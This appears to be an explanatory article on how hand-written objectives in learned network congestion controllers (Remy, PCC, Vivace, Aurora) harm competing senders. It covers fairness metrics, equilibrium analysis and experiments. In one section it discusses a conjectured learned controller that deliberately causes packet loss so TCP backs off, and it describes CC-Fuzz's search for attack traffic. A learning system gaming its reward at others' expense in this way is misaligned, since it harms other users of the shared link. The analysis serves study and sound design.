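# Side effects of hand-written objectives in learned network controllers and similar systems

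## What does a learned network controller optimise, and whom else does it affect?

Congestion control is the algorithm a sender on a computer network uses to decide how fast to send. For decades engineers wrote these algorithms by hand, as short lists of rules. To create a learned network controller, a designer instead writes down an objective, which is a score such as throughput minus penalties for delay and lost packets, and a program searches for sending behaviour that raises the score. People who work on reinforcement learning call this objective a reward, and people who work on game theory or online optimisation call it a utility.

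The usual objective counts only the throughput, delay and loss of one sender, even though other people use the same link. A controller might raise its score by finding idle capacity or by taking capacity from another sender. Roads and radio bands have similar problems. Internet congestion control is the main case here because researchers publish the objectives as formulas and can put two senders on a test link to measure what each one loses.

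### Two senders on one link

Two people in one house are each uploading a large file over a shared 10 Mbps connection. Each upload is a flow, a stream of packets from a sender to a receiver, and the connection is the bottleneck, the link whose capacity limits them both. If both send at 5 Mbps, packets leave the router as fast as they arrive. If both send at 6 Mbps, 12 megabits arrive every second but only 10 leave, and the rest wait in a queue. Everybody usually shares one first-in, first-out queue, so the round-trip time (RTT), the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, rises for both people even when only one is sending too fast. Once the queue is full, the router discards packets.

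Engineers state buffer size relative to the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data in transit when the link is full and the queue is empty. With an RTT of 40 milliseconds, the BDP of this link is 10 Mbps × 0.04 s = 400 kilobits, or about 33 full-size packets. If traffic arrives 2 Mbps faster than the link can send it, a buffer of one BDP fills in 0.2 seconds. The full buffer doubles the RTT to 80 milliseconds.

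APNIC's *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022) explains that there are too many flows to allocate bandwidth centrally, so each endpoint sets its own sending rate from signals like loss and delay. A sender typically has no information about the link's capacity, how many other senders share it, or which algorithms they run.

The designers of TCP, the Internet's dominant transport protocol, treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion. A TCP sender keeps a congestion window, which Allman, in *TCP Congestion Control*, defines as a limit on the amount of data it can send before acknowledgements come back. According to Winstein and Balakrishnan's *TCP ex Machina*, the version called NewReno adds a fixed amount to the window every round trip while no packets are lost, and halves the window after a loss. This caution followed an episode in October 1986, when throughput between two sites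 in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. Senders had been responding to loss by resending the lost packets, which added load to links that were already overloaded.

Halving also evens out the shares. Suppose our two uploads run at 8 and 2 Mbps when both lose a packet. They drop to 4 and 1, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3. Then both climb by equal steps, and the gap stays at 3 until the next loss halves it again. This example assumes long-running flows that get the same feedback at the same moment. Real flows have different RTTs, and Illick, Roger and colleagues, in *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays*, treat those differences as fundamental to how competing flows divide a link. Under the classic TCP rule, the flow with the shorter RTT gets more because it increases its rate more often.

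The main reason to replace a rule that works this well is that a flow can lose packets for reasons other than its own sending rate. *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2014) lists four possible causes of a lost packet: the flow is causing most of the congestion, it had bad luck at a small buffer, a faster competing flow is causing the congestion, or the loss is random and unrelated to congestion. Halving the sending rate is right in the first case but reduces performance in the other three. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, ran Cubic, the default TCP congestion control in Linux, on a 30 Mbps link that carried no other traffic and dropped 1% of packets at random. Cubic kept backing off and left much of the link unused.

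### Three ways to derive a controller from an objective

Remy, which Winstein and Balakrishnan presented in 2013, generates its rules offline. The designer supplies a range of assumed networks, a model of the traffic and an objective, such as log(throughput) − δ · log(delay), where δ sets how much delay matters. Remy then simulates candidate rules on many random networks, with every sender running the same candidate, and keeps those with the highest total score across all senders. The result is a lookup table, with 162 to 204 rules in the general-purpose versions. Each rule maps three running measurements to a change in the window and a minimum gap between packets. The search takes a few hours on a large server, and the table never changes afterwards.

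PCC (Performance-oriented Congestion Control) has no offline phase. A sender at rate r tries a slightly higher rate and a slightly lower one, each for about one or two round trips, computes the utility of each, and moves towards the better one. To avoid reacting to noise, it runs four trials in random order and moves only if the same rate gives higher utility in both comparisons. Each sender acts only on its own utility, which Dong and colleagues call selfish. A successor, PCC Vivace, keeps this approach but uses a different formula.

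Aurora, from Jay and colleagues, uses deep reinforcement learning. A neural network picks actions in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase rewards over time. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Its input is a short history of how delay is changing, how delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how many packets were sent per acknowledgement. Its output is a change in sending rate. The reward is a weighted sum of throughput, latency and loss. Aurora was trained with one sender on the simulated link. Researchers are still building on this design. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), for example, compares ways of making it fairer when several flows compete.

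The three methods differ in whose results count towards the score. Remy's designers add up results across senders because a sender that maximises only its own throughput always gains by sending another packet, and they point out that a network of such senders would end in congestion collapse. But even Remy's total covers only senders that run Remy's own algorithm in the simulation, so it excludes a sender running Cubic.

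### Misspecification and externality

An objective is misspecified when maximising it gives results that its designer, or the people the designer answers to, would not endorse. PCC's first utility function, throughput minus lost traffic, is an example. If x is the sending rate and L is the fraction of packets lost, throughput is x(1 − L), lost traffic is xL, and the utility is x(1 − 2L). When many senders share a link, one sender's extra packets barely change L, so each sender gains by speeding up as long as L is below one half. The loss rate therefore climbs towards 50% as more senders join. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues multiplied the throughput term by a cut-off that falls steeply once loss passes 5%, which holds the loss rate to about 5% in the worst case.

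This can also happen without a learning algorithm. Winstein and Balakrishnan describe engineers who judged new kinds of link by how well TCP ran over them. Since TCP slows down after a loss, some of these engineers worked hard to hide losses from it, and the resulting links often scored well but had intolerably long delays. Winstein and Balakrishnan also acknowledge that their own objective "need not (indeed, does not)" match what users really want.

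An externality is a harm or benefit that one party's choice brings to others and that the party's own objective leaves out. A sender that keeps a shared queue full delays everyone's packets, while keeping the queue short reduces the delay for other senders too. Jay and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent trained in competition with TCP "might learn to occasionally cause packet loss" so that TCP backs off and leaves it the capacity. They did not observe this, but if it happened, the agent's user would get more throughput, exactly as the designer intended, and TCP users would get less.

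The same behaviour can be a misspecified objective or a harm to outsiders, depending on who owns the flows. If a company runs a greedy controller on every machine in its data centre, the objective is misspecified, because the company itself loses whatever one flow takes from another. When the same controller runs on a laptop on the public Internet, the loss falls on a stranger. PCC's 50% packet loss rate was an example of both problems, because each sender ignored the losses it caused for the others, and the designers had to care about those losses since all the senders ran PCC.

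A designer who discovers that an objective is misspecified has good reason to rewrite it, but one whose controller does well by making things worse for other users has no such reason unless somebody supplies one. In the PCC paper, the designers fixed the 50% loss rate but accepted that PCC would treat TCP badly on the public Internet, arguing that this was comparable to selfish practices that were already common.

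### Measuring who loses

The usual measure of how evenly flows share a link is Jain's index. For n flows with rates x₁ to xₙ it is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 when all rates are equal and 1/n when one flow has everything. If one of our two uploads gets twice the rate of the other, the index is (2 + 1)² / (2 · (4 + 1)) = 0.90. This is close to 1, even though one person waits twice as long as the other for a file of the same size. With two flows the index can't fall below 0.5, even when one flow gets nothing, because (x₁ + x₂)² is never smaller than x₁² + x₂².

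Harm measures what a flow loses when another joins it. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* as a way to judge whether a new algorithm is fit to deploy. Let x be a flow's performance alone and y its performance with a competitor. Harm is (x − y)/x for quantities where more is better, such as throughput, and (y − x)/y where less is better, such as latency. Either way it runs from 0 (harmless) to 1. In their example, Alice is on a video call at 15 Mbps with 40 ms of latency when her roommate starts a large transfer. Her throughput drops to 10 Mbps, a harm of 0.33, and her latency rises to 50 ms, a harm of 0.2.

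Raw harm has an awkward feature: a flow that used to fill the link by itself suffers a harm of 0.5 from a perfectly polite newcomer. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, therefore subtract the harm that equal sharing would cause, and call the remainder relative harm. For two flows that each could fill the link alone, the measures line up like this:

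| Split of the link | Jain's index | Throughput harm to the smaller flow | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60 : 40 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 67 : 33 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 75 : 25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 100 : 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) give a sense of what is normal. They put real Internet services in competition and found that the losing service got 72% of its fair share on average, and only 16% in one case. If each service could have used at least half the link and together they filled it, 72% would mean a split of 64 to 36. Jain's fairness index would then be 0.93, close to its maximum of 1.

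The index also doesn't show which algorithm's flows get more than an equal share, which anyone worried about a new algorithm's effect on existing users needs to know. The 2026 paper reports two tests in which three flows of BBR, an algorithm from Google, compete with one Cubic flow. Both tests score 0.8, but the relative harm to Cubic is −0.2 in the first and +0.2 in the second. If Cubic alone would have filled the link, it got about 45% of the capacity in the first test and about 5% in the second, where an equal share is 25%.

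Unequal shares can also be harmless. If one flow uses only 10% of a link because its application has no more to send, a newcomer that takes the other 90% does it no harm. Yet Jain's index, computed from the raw rates, is 0.61, the same as if the newcomer had forced the first flow down to 10%. This is partly due to how people use the index. Jain (1994), in *Fairness*, first divides each flow's rate by its max-min fair share, which is found by raising all flows equally until some have as much as they can use and then splitting the remainder among the others. Computed that way, the index for this example is 1. But the tester has to know how much each flow could have used, and many tests assume that every flow has endless data to send.

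Equal shares can also do damage through delay. If a video call and a file transfer each get half the link while the transfer keeps the buffer full, an index computed from throughput will be 1 even though the call becomes unusable. Latency harm measures this, but only relative to the delay the flow had before, so a flow whose own algorithm already fills the buffer suffers no latency harm from another that does the same. Harm also takes more work to measure, because somebody has to run each flow both alone and alongside others. Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022) give the need for extra data as one of their reservations about harm in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*.

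## Why does maximising one's own utility cost other senders?

On a full link, one sender can gain throughput only if others lose it. How aggressively a sender transmits, and how much throughput the others lose, depend on the utility function it maximises. *Don't Hate the Player, Hate the Game* (Thaker, Zaharia and Hashimoto, 2021) sets up a model simple enough to calculate both.

### One link, many senders

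The link carries C packets per time step. Sender i chooses a rate xᵢ, and the rates of all n senders add up to B. While B is below C, every sender gets the throughput it asks for. Above C, the router splits the capacity in proportion to the sending rates, so sender i gets C · xᵢ/B. The excess packets wait in a queue, which adds (B − C)/C time steps of delay for everyone. Sender i's utility is

uᵢ = min(C, B) · xᵢ/B − αᵢ · xᵢ · g((B − C)/C)

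where the second term is zero if B is below C. The function g turns delay into a penalty that rises more and more steeply, such as g(z) = z². The weight αᵢ sets how much delay matters to sender i, so it is high for a video call and low for a large file transfer. To keep the algebra short, Thaker and colleagues leave out packet loss and assume that the queue empties after every time step.

If every sender has the same α, their utilities add up to min(C, B) − α · B · g((B − C)/C). When B is below C, this total rises one for one with B. Above C, throughput stops rising but the delay penalty keeps growing. The total therefore peaks at B = C, where the link is full and the queue is empty.

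Selfish senders go beyond an equal split. Suppose n senders each send at C/n, and one of them raises its rate slightly. For every unit it adds, its own throughput rises by only 1 − 1/n, because the extra packets also crowd out a few of its own. The squared delay penalty is still practically zero at this point, so it offsets almost none of the gain. Each of the other n − 1 senders loses 1/n, and together they lose exactly what the first sender gained.

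With two senders, then, half of every extra unit comes from the other sender, and with a hundred, 99% comes from the others. A lone sender gains nothing by going past C, so a utility function that leads to overshoot on a shared link works perfectly when one sender has the link to itself. Aurora trained alone on a simulated link, where this problem can't appear.

### What the overshoot costs

The senders keep speeding up until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of rates from which no sender gains by changing only its own. The paper doesn't work out the equal-α case in numbers. The figures below are a separate calculation from its formula, with C = 1, α = 1 and g(z) = z². Setting the derivative of uᵢ to zero, with every sender at B/n, gives

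(1 − 1/n)/B = (B − 1)² + 2 · (B/n) · (B − 1)

The left side of the equation is the throughput a sender gains from one more unit of rate. The right side is the delay penalty on that unit, plus the added penalty on the packets the sender was already sending. The equation leaves out other senders' packets, which wait in the same queue.

| Senders | Total rate B at equilibrium | Utility of each sender | Utility of each if B = C | Share of the best total that remains |
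|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.457 | 0.500 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 41% |
| 100 | 1.74 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 5% |

At equilibrium, every sender gets 1/n of the link, the same throughput it would have had at B = C. All of the lost utility comes from delay. Jain's index, computed from throughput, is 1 in every row.

The two-sender case is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two uploads on a 10 Mbps link, suppose each sender can choose either 5 Mbps or the equilibrium rate of 6.3 Mbps. If both choose 5, each has a utility of 0.5. If one chooses 6.3 and the other stays at 5, the faster sender gets 0.547 and the slower one 0.434. If both choose 6.3, each gets 0.457. A sender does better with 6.3 whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.457 when they could have had 0.5.

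At this equilibrium, a sender that slowed down very slightly would lose almost no utility, because the reduced delay would offset the lost throughput. The other sender would gain about 0.73 in utility for each unit of rate removed, 0.40 from higher throughput and 0.33 from reduced delay. This 0.73 is the externality, and some proposed rewards are designed to penalize the sender for it.

The decline with n is a general result. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which players contribute to a pool, the pool returns some function of the total contribution, and each player gets a share in proportion to what it put in. The motivating example was a cryptocurrency exchange that executes all trades in a single batch, but the equal-α link has the same form. The paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if the function is concave (each further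 unit adds no more than the one before) and eventually falls back to zero. In that equilibrium all players contribute the same amount, and with two or more players the total contribution is always above the optimum. The price of anarchy, which is the best total payoff divided by the equilibrium total payoff, grows at least in proportion to the number of players. In the table above, this ratio is 1.1 for two senders, 2.4 for ten and 18 for a hundred.

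The proof needs a slightly stricter condition than concavity, and the link meets that condition only above capacity. The proof still applies here because there can't be an equilibrium below capacity, where every sender would gain by speeding up.

Making all the senders more sensitive to delay helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. With ten senders, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers B from 1.61 to 1.18 and increases the senders' share of the best total from 41% to 61%. The theorem still applies, so that share goes to zero as more senders join.

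These percentages depend on the penalty function, so they aren't predictions about real links. A utility near zero only means that, under this formula, the delay cancels out most of the value of the throughput. The direction of the error carries over to other penalties, because each sender counts only its own share of the delay it causes, and that share shrinks as the number of senders grows.

### When some senders mind delay more than others

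Real applications differ in their sensitivity to delay, α, and the ones with high values fare worst. As the queue grows, a sender with a high α cuts its rate, and a sender with a low α takes the freed capacity. Thaker and colleagues ask when the most delay-sensitive sender will still send anything.

Their answer starts with a sender that is silent while the others send at a total rate S above C. Its first packet would add throughput at a rate of C/S and incur a delay penalty of α · g((S − C)/C). Sending is worthwhile if the throughput gain exceeds the penalty. However, S depends on every sender's α, and equilibria are hard to calculate when senders have different values of α.

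So Thaker and colleagues replace S with a worst case. They imagine that all n senders have the lowest α in the group, and call the resulting total rate B_sym. They prove that the real total can't exceed B_sym, and that a sender's best rate never goes up when the others send more. If the silent sender would start sending against a total of B_sym, it will therefore send against the real total too. This gives the safety bound

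α_max < C / (B_sym · g((B_sym − C)/C))

and any sender whose α is below the bound has a rate above zero at equilibrium.

Thaker and colleagues try this on a 10 Mbps link shared by a file transfer, a Skype voice call and a Google Meet video call. They calculate each α by assuming that an application's utility is zero when it only just meets its published or estimated minimum requirements. With a squared penalty, α is then the fraction of the link that the application needs, divided by the square of the delay it tolerates in seconds. Google Meet needs a tenth of the link and tolerates 0.1 seconds, so its α is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The file transfer has the lowest α, 0.879, which gives a bound of 4.375. Skype's α of 1.245 is below the bound, so Skype and the file transfer can coexist. Google Meet's α is above it, and they conclude that Google Meet is too delay-sensitive to share the link with the other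 two.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. A sender below the bound is safe, but a sender above it may or may not be shut out, because the bound rests on a worst case. It's possible to solve the three equilibrium equations directly, which the paper doesn't do, and the last column of this table shows the result:

| Application | Bandwidth needed | Delay tolerated | α | Throughput at equilibrium |
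|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 8.8 Mbps | 1,000 ms | 0.879 | 5.4 Mbps |
| Skype voice call | 2 Mbps | 400 ms | 1.245 | 4.4 Mbps |
| Google Meet | 1 Mbps | 100 ms | 10 | 0.17 Mbps |

Google Meet still gets about 1.7% of the link, or 0.17 Mbps, and would stop sending only if its α were above roughly 12.5. But nobody could hold a video call at that rate, especially with the queueing delay of about 260 milliseconds that all three applications experience at this equilibrium. The bound is therefore too strict about which applications get shut out, and meeting it guarantees very little, since a rate above zero can still be too low to be useful.

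The gap between 4.375 and 12.5 is consistent with the paper's simulations. Thaker and colleagues simulated one delay-sensitive sender competing with two aggressive ones and raised its α until it stopped sending. The bound was at most a factor of four below the true threshold, and it was closest when the aggressive senders gave delay the least weight.

In this model, a sender goes silent because silence gives it zero utility and sending would give it less. A real video call would probably carry on at poor quality. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a penalty that shrinks as the sender's own throughput falls, but leave the analysis to future work. They see the bound mainly as a demonstration that people could check for conflicts before deployment if designers declared their utilities.

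### PCC Vivace's utility function

Thaker and colleagues take each application's utility as given. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, were free to choose theirs, and they chose it so that they could prove what happens when several senders maximise it at once. After each short measurement period, a Vivace sender computes

u = xᵗ − b · x · (dRTT/dT) − c · x · L

The first term rewards a higher sending rate x. The exponent t is 0.9 by default, so each extra megabit adds slightly less utility than the one before. The second term penalises delay through dRTT/dT, the rate at which the round-trip time is rising. This rate is positive while a queue is growing and zero while its length is constant. The third term penalises L, the fraction of packets lost.

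Penalising the growth of delay, instead of delay itself, encourages a sender to slow down even when its new rate is still too high. Dong and colleagues give the example of a sender that runs at twice the link's capacity for one period and then tries a slightly lower rate that is still above capacity. The queue is longer in the second period, so a penalty on delay itself would make the lower rate look worse, even though slowing down was right. Delay grows less in the second period, so a penalty on its growth favours the lower rate.

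The drawback is that Vivace does not penalise a sender for a queue that stays long. The design uses this to compete with Cubic. When Cubic flows keep a buffer almost permanently full, the RTT barely changes, so the delay term drops out and Vivace competes on loss alone. A sender that kept backing off from Cubic's queue would end up with very little capacity.

The Vivace paper's first theorem states that if n Vivace senders with the same utility function share one bottleneck, their rates converge to the same value. The earlier PCC paper by Dong and colleagues explains why, using a 100 Mbps link with one sender at 90 Mbps and another at 10. If the fast sender speeds up by 1%, it adds noticeable congestion and suffers the extra loss on all of its 90 Mbps, so it gains by slowing down instead. If the slow sender speeds up by 1%, it gains because it adds very little congestion and has little traffic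 to lose.

The second theorem is more surprising after the calculation above, because it shows that selfish senders can settle at exactly B = C. There is no queue at equilibrium if

b ≥ t · n²⁻ᵗ · Cᵗ⁻¹

Vivace's delay penalty is linear, so it penalises overshoot from the first excess packet, whereas a squared penalty is flat where the queue begins and barely penalises a small overshoot. At B = C, where every sender's rate is C/n, one more unit of rate raises the sender's utility by t · (C/n)ᵗ⁻¹. The delay it causes lowers that utility by b/n, because only 1/n of the delayed traffic is the sender's own. Requiring the loss to be at least as large as the gain gives the condition in the theorem.

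The penalty b has to grow slightly faster than the number of senders, n, to make up for the delay that each sender causes others but leaves out of its own utility. Dong and colleagues set b = 900, the value the formula gives for 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link. Two senders on a 10 Mbps link would need only about 1.5. A large b also penalises senders for RTT changes that queues didn't cause, and on an emulated mobile network the designers got better results with b = 2.

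The first PCC design depends on n in the same way. The proof of a fair equilibrium requires the steepness of its 5% loss cut-off to be at least 2.2(n − 1) once there are more than about 46 senders. In both designs, somebody has to guess how many senders will share the link, because the senders can't find out for themselves. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025) point out in *Contracts* that a flow can't distinguish competing with three other flows from competing with one flow that imitates their combined traffic, although its fair share is a quarter in the first case and a half in the second.

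### Who sets the penalty

Equal rates come from equal penalties. Dong and colleagues also analyse a version in which each sender has its own loss penalty cᵢ:

uᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ · (1/(1 − L) − 1)

A network operator can provably produce any division of the link by setting each sender's penalty cᵢ to the link's capacity C divided by the rate that sender should have. For a split of 7.5 and 2.5 Mbps on a 10 Mbps link, the penalties would be 1.33 and 4.

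Dong and colleagues present this as a tool for central control, but one sender can also use it against another. Suppose both uploads have a penalty of 2, so each gets 5 Mbps and no packets are lost. Then one person lowers their penalty to 1.33 and the other doesn't react. Solving for the new equilibrium gives 6.2 Mbps for the first person and 3.8 for the second, and both now lose about 8% of their packets. The first person's objective doesn't include the second person's loss, and the first person has no reason to change the setting back.

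Some later designs build in differences between senders. In *Hercules* (2024), another online-learning controller, each connection's utility depends on the minimum and maximum rates it needs. According to the paper, connections sharing one bottleneck converge to an equilibrium whatever their requirements.

### Tolerating random loss means causing congestion loss

In Vivace, the loss penalty c sets how much random loss a sender tolerates before it slows down. If a link drops a fraction p of packets at random, a single sender gains utility by sending faster, up to the link's capacity C, as long as c is at most t · Cᵗ⁻¹/p, where t is the exponent on sending rate in the utility function. Dong and colleagues use c = 11.35 to tolerate 5% random loss on a 100 Mbps link.

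But a sender can't distinguish random loss from congestion loss. If its utility still rises with its rate at 5% random loss, the utility will also rise when other senders are causing most of that 5%. Dong and colleagues work out what follows when n senders compete on a link with no random loss at all. They leave out the delay term, and their formula becomes simple when t = 1:

L = (p · n − 1)/(n − 1)

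When the loss tolerance p is 5%, the equilibrium loss rate L is zero with 20 senders or fewer, 2.6% with 40, (5 − 1)/99 or about 4% with 100, and 4.9% with 1,000. L approaches p as more senders join, because each sender contributes less to the loss.

PCC's first utility function is an extreme case of the same formula. Its loss penalty is c = 2, which gives a loss rate of p = 50%.

The default t = 0.9 makes the result worse. For 100 senders with p = 5%, the full formula gives a loss rate of about 6.9%, which is above the 5% tolerance. When t is below 1, an extra megabit is worth more to a sender that has few, and with 100 senders sharing the link, they all have few. A sender tuned to accept 5% loss at full speed therefore accepts a higher loss rate at a hundredth of that speed.

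The analysis so far leaves out the delay penalty. With b = 900, the theory predicts no queue for up to 1,000 senders on a gigabit link, and without a queue there is no congestion loss. In the designers' tests, though, the full version's loss rate also rose as they added senders. They suggest this was due to measurement noise and to senders constantly trying new rates instead of staying at the equilibrium.

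A 4% loss rate most affects flows that react to loss. The long-run rate of a classic TCP flow is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so if other senders raise the loss rate on a link from 1% to 4%, the flow's long-run rate halves.

Agarwal and colleagues show that a similar trade-off affects hand-written algorithms. In their account, a fair algorithm needs a fixed relation, which they call a contract, between a congestion signal, such as delay or loss, and each flow's sending rate. If rate is proportional to 1/delay, as in the TCP variant Vegas, ten flows on a link need ten times the queueing delay of one flow before each slows to a tenth of the capacity. If rate is proportional to 1/delay², as in Google's Swift, they need only about three times the delay. But the steeper relation is more sensitive to noise. A measurement error that changes Vegas's rate by a factor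 of two changes Swift's by a factor of four. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance of noise, congestion has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flows.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that starting from a utility function hides this kind of trade-off, because it gives the designer an "illusion of unilaterally optimizing latency or throughput". This describes the first PCC utility fairly, since it looked reasonable until somebody worked out the equilibrium. It fits Vivace less well, because Vivace's designers derived the loss trade-off from their utility function and published it. A designer can find the trade-off in the utility function, but only by doing the algebra for many senders.

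### What the proofs assume

The equilibrium results for Vivace and for the model of Thaker and colleagues all concern a single bottleneck. When a flow crosses two congested links, even identical algorithms can produce unequal rates. Agarwal and colleagues analyse two links of equal capacity, with one long flow crossing both and one short flow on each. If all three flows use Vegas, the long flow's measured delay is twice that of the short flows, so it gets a third of each link and the short flows get two thirds. With Swift's rule, the ratio would be four to one.

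The proofs also assume that every sender maximises a known utility of the right mathematical form. This excludes Cubic, the most important competitor on the Internet, because its designers wrote rules for reacting to losses and didn't derive them from such a utility. Vivace's equal-rates theorem therefore doesn't cover a Vivace flow that shares a link with Cubic. Thaker and colleagues also note that their senders all choose rates at the same time, whereas a real sender may join a link that another sender has already filled. If the earlier sender doesn't slow down, newcomers face a long queue from the start, and many more utilities become unsafe.

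Finally, an equilibrium only describes what happens if the senders reach it. *Hercules* argues from the shape of the utility functions that an equilibrium exists, but Thaker and colleagues have no proof that their senders converge to it. In simulation, the senders did settle down, and a brute-force search confirmed that none of them could then gain by changing its rate.

Dong and colleagues have a convergence proof for Vivace, but it covers a different rule from the one their program uses. In the proof, a sender starts with very large rate changes and makes them steadily smaller. On a real link, this could make its rate jump between 1 and 500 Mbps within tens of milliseconds, and later leave it too slow to detect free capacity. The program starts with small steps and makes them larger when several in a row go in the same direction. When Agarwal and colleagues ran two to eight identical Vivace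 flows over emulated links of 24, 48 and 96 Mbps, the flows didn't reliably get equal rates.

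## What happened when learned controllers shared a link?

Vivace came with a proof that its senders would reach equal rates, and the experimental results could be checked against it. Jay and colleagues designed Aurora without such a proof, and without Remy's joint optimisation across senders or PCC's equilibrium analysis. They warned that it could well be unfair to other flows. Other researchers have since run it on shared links.

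### Aurora alone and in company

Aurora's reward is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One more packet per second is worth 10 points, the same as 10 milliseconds less delay or half a percentage point less loss. Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput against latency on their training links, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second, or 1.2 to 6 Mbps.

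Suppose two senders share a 6 Mbps link at 250 packets per second each. If one takes another 50 packets per second from the other, it gains 500 points, enough to offset the penalty for an extra half second of delay or 25 percentage points of loss. Aurora trained alone, so its training did not include this tradeoff.

Jay and colleagues also tested Aurora with one sender per link. It used almost all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps, with much less delay than Cubic, even though the fastest link had more than 20 times the capacity of any in training.

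Aurora did much worse when it shared a link. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran Aurora with multiple flows on an 80 Mbps link with a 60 ms RTT and a buffer of 8 BDP, and it left the other flows no bandwidth. They also ran one Aurora flow against a growing number of Cubic flows on a 100 Mbps link. Aurora and BBR had the worst results of the algorithms tested, with 10 to 60 times the throughput of the average Cubic flow. Liao and colleagues were presenting a rival controller, Astraea, so they had an interest in Aurora doing badly. But a University of Sussex group with no competing design also found that Aurora performed poorly when its flows competed with each other or with TCP.

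Liao and colleagues blame the reward, which emphasises throughput and has no term for equal shares. The numbers support this explanation. At 80 Mbps, a full link adds about 66,700 points for throughput, while the 0.48 seconds of delay from a full buffer subtracts only 480. A sender would score higher by keeping the buffer full if this gained it just 0.7% more of the link. However, Aurora's neural network doesn't calculate the reward after training, and it trained on slower links, where delay counted for much more, so what it learned may differ from what the formula favours on a fast link.

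Another explanation is that Aurora's inputs are measurements of delay and acknowledgements, and the sender's own rate can't be worked out from them. Suppose one flow sends at 72 Mbps and another at 8, and both get the same inputs. Aurora then changes both rates by the same percentage. If both slow down by 10%, their rates become 64.8 and 7.2 Mbps, and the ratio is still nine to one, whereas classic TCP would narrow the gap. This explains why nothing pushes Aurora flows towards equal shares, but not why one flow ends up with everything.

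In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021) trained Aurora with competitors. Their simulator imitates data-centre network cards and can run thousands of flows at once. In the simplest case, with two machines sending one flow each, the flows never settled at stable rates. The researchers then tested controllers on 128 to 8,192 flows converging on one receiver, and Aurora had long periods of packet loss at every size.

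Researchers still often test new controllers without competing traffic. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025) reports throughput within 4% of Cubic's and almost no packet loss, while Cubic lost about 500 packets. It leaves large-scale tests with competing TCP flows to future work. Aurora's results were similarly good before it was tested against competing traffic.

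### Could a controller learn to make TCP back off?

Jay and colleagues also warned that an agent trained against TCP might cause packet loss on purpose to make TCP slow down. This was a conjecture, and Aurora couldn't have learned to do it because it never encountered TCP in training.

Aurora's reward would favor the trick, though. Suppose a burst of packets raises the sender's own loss rate by 5 percentage points for one measurement interval, which lowers its reward by 100 points. If TCP then backs off and frees 50 packets per second, the sender gains 500 points in every interval until TCP recovers. Aurora's training algorithm can credit the burst for these gains, because it discounts rewards by only 1% per interval. A gain 69 intervals later still counts for half. Vivace is less likely to find the trick, because it compares only the immediate results of slightly different rates.

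Ray and Seshan (2022), in *CC-Fuzz*, showed that an automatic search can find traffic that severely degrades TCP's performance. Their tool for stress-testing congestion control uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines hundreds of traffic patterns and keeps the most damaging ones. Each pattern specifies when a second source injects packets into a simulated 12 Mbps link. Patterns score well if they reduce the tested flow's throughput with few packets. Against TCP Reno, a classic version of TCP, the search produced a pattern similar to a known attack, in which short bursts hit just as TCP resends its lost packets, forcing it to wait through another timeout.

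This makes the conjecture more plausible, because low-traffic patterns of this kind exist and a search can find them without being given the attack. But Ray and Seshan scored the patterns on the damage they did to TCP, while the conjecture is about a sender that is scored only on its own performance and finds the same behaviour because it improves that performance. Such a sender would also have to time its bursts from its own delay and loss measurements, whereas CC-Fuzz could replay each pattern against an identical simulation until it worked.

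### The Sussex experiments

The most systematic comparison is *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025), from the Sussex group. The group compared four learned controllers (Vivace, Orca, Sage and Astraea) with Cubic and BBRv3, the third version of Google's BBR. They ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours on emulated links, which carry real packets through software that imitates a link's capacity and delay. They used buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 BDP and ran each experiment five times.

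Orca is a hybrid in which Cubic adjusts the congestion window after every acknowledgement and a neural network resets it at longer intervals. Its reward uses power, which is throughput divided by delay. Its designers argued that power and the Cubic component would together make Orca fair.

Mazilu and colleagues measured goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives. In one set of tests, a single Cubic flow started first and the tested flow joined it. In another, the tested flow started first and a growing number of Cubic flows joined it on a 100 Mbps link with a 30-millisecond round-trip time.

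| Tested flow | Buffer | Joining one Cubic flow | Joined by several Cubic flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 0.2 BDP | Takes most of the link | Nearly 100 times the average Cubic flow |
| Orca | 1 BDP | Closer to an even split | Less dominant |
| Orca | 4 BDP | Gets less than Cubic | Less than the average Cubic flow |
| Vivace | All three | Gets less than Cubic | No more than the average Cubic flow |
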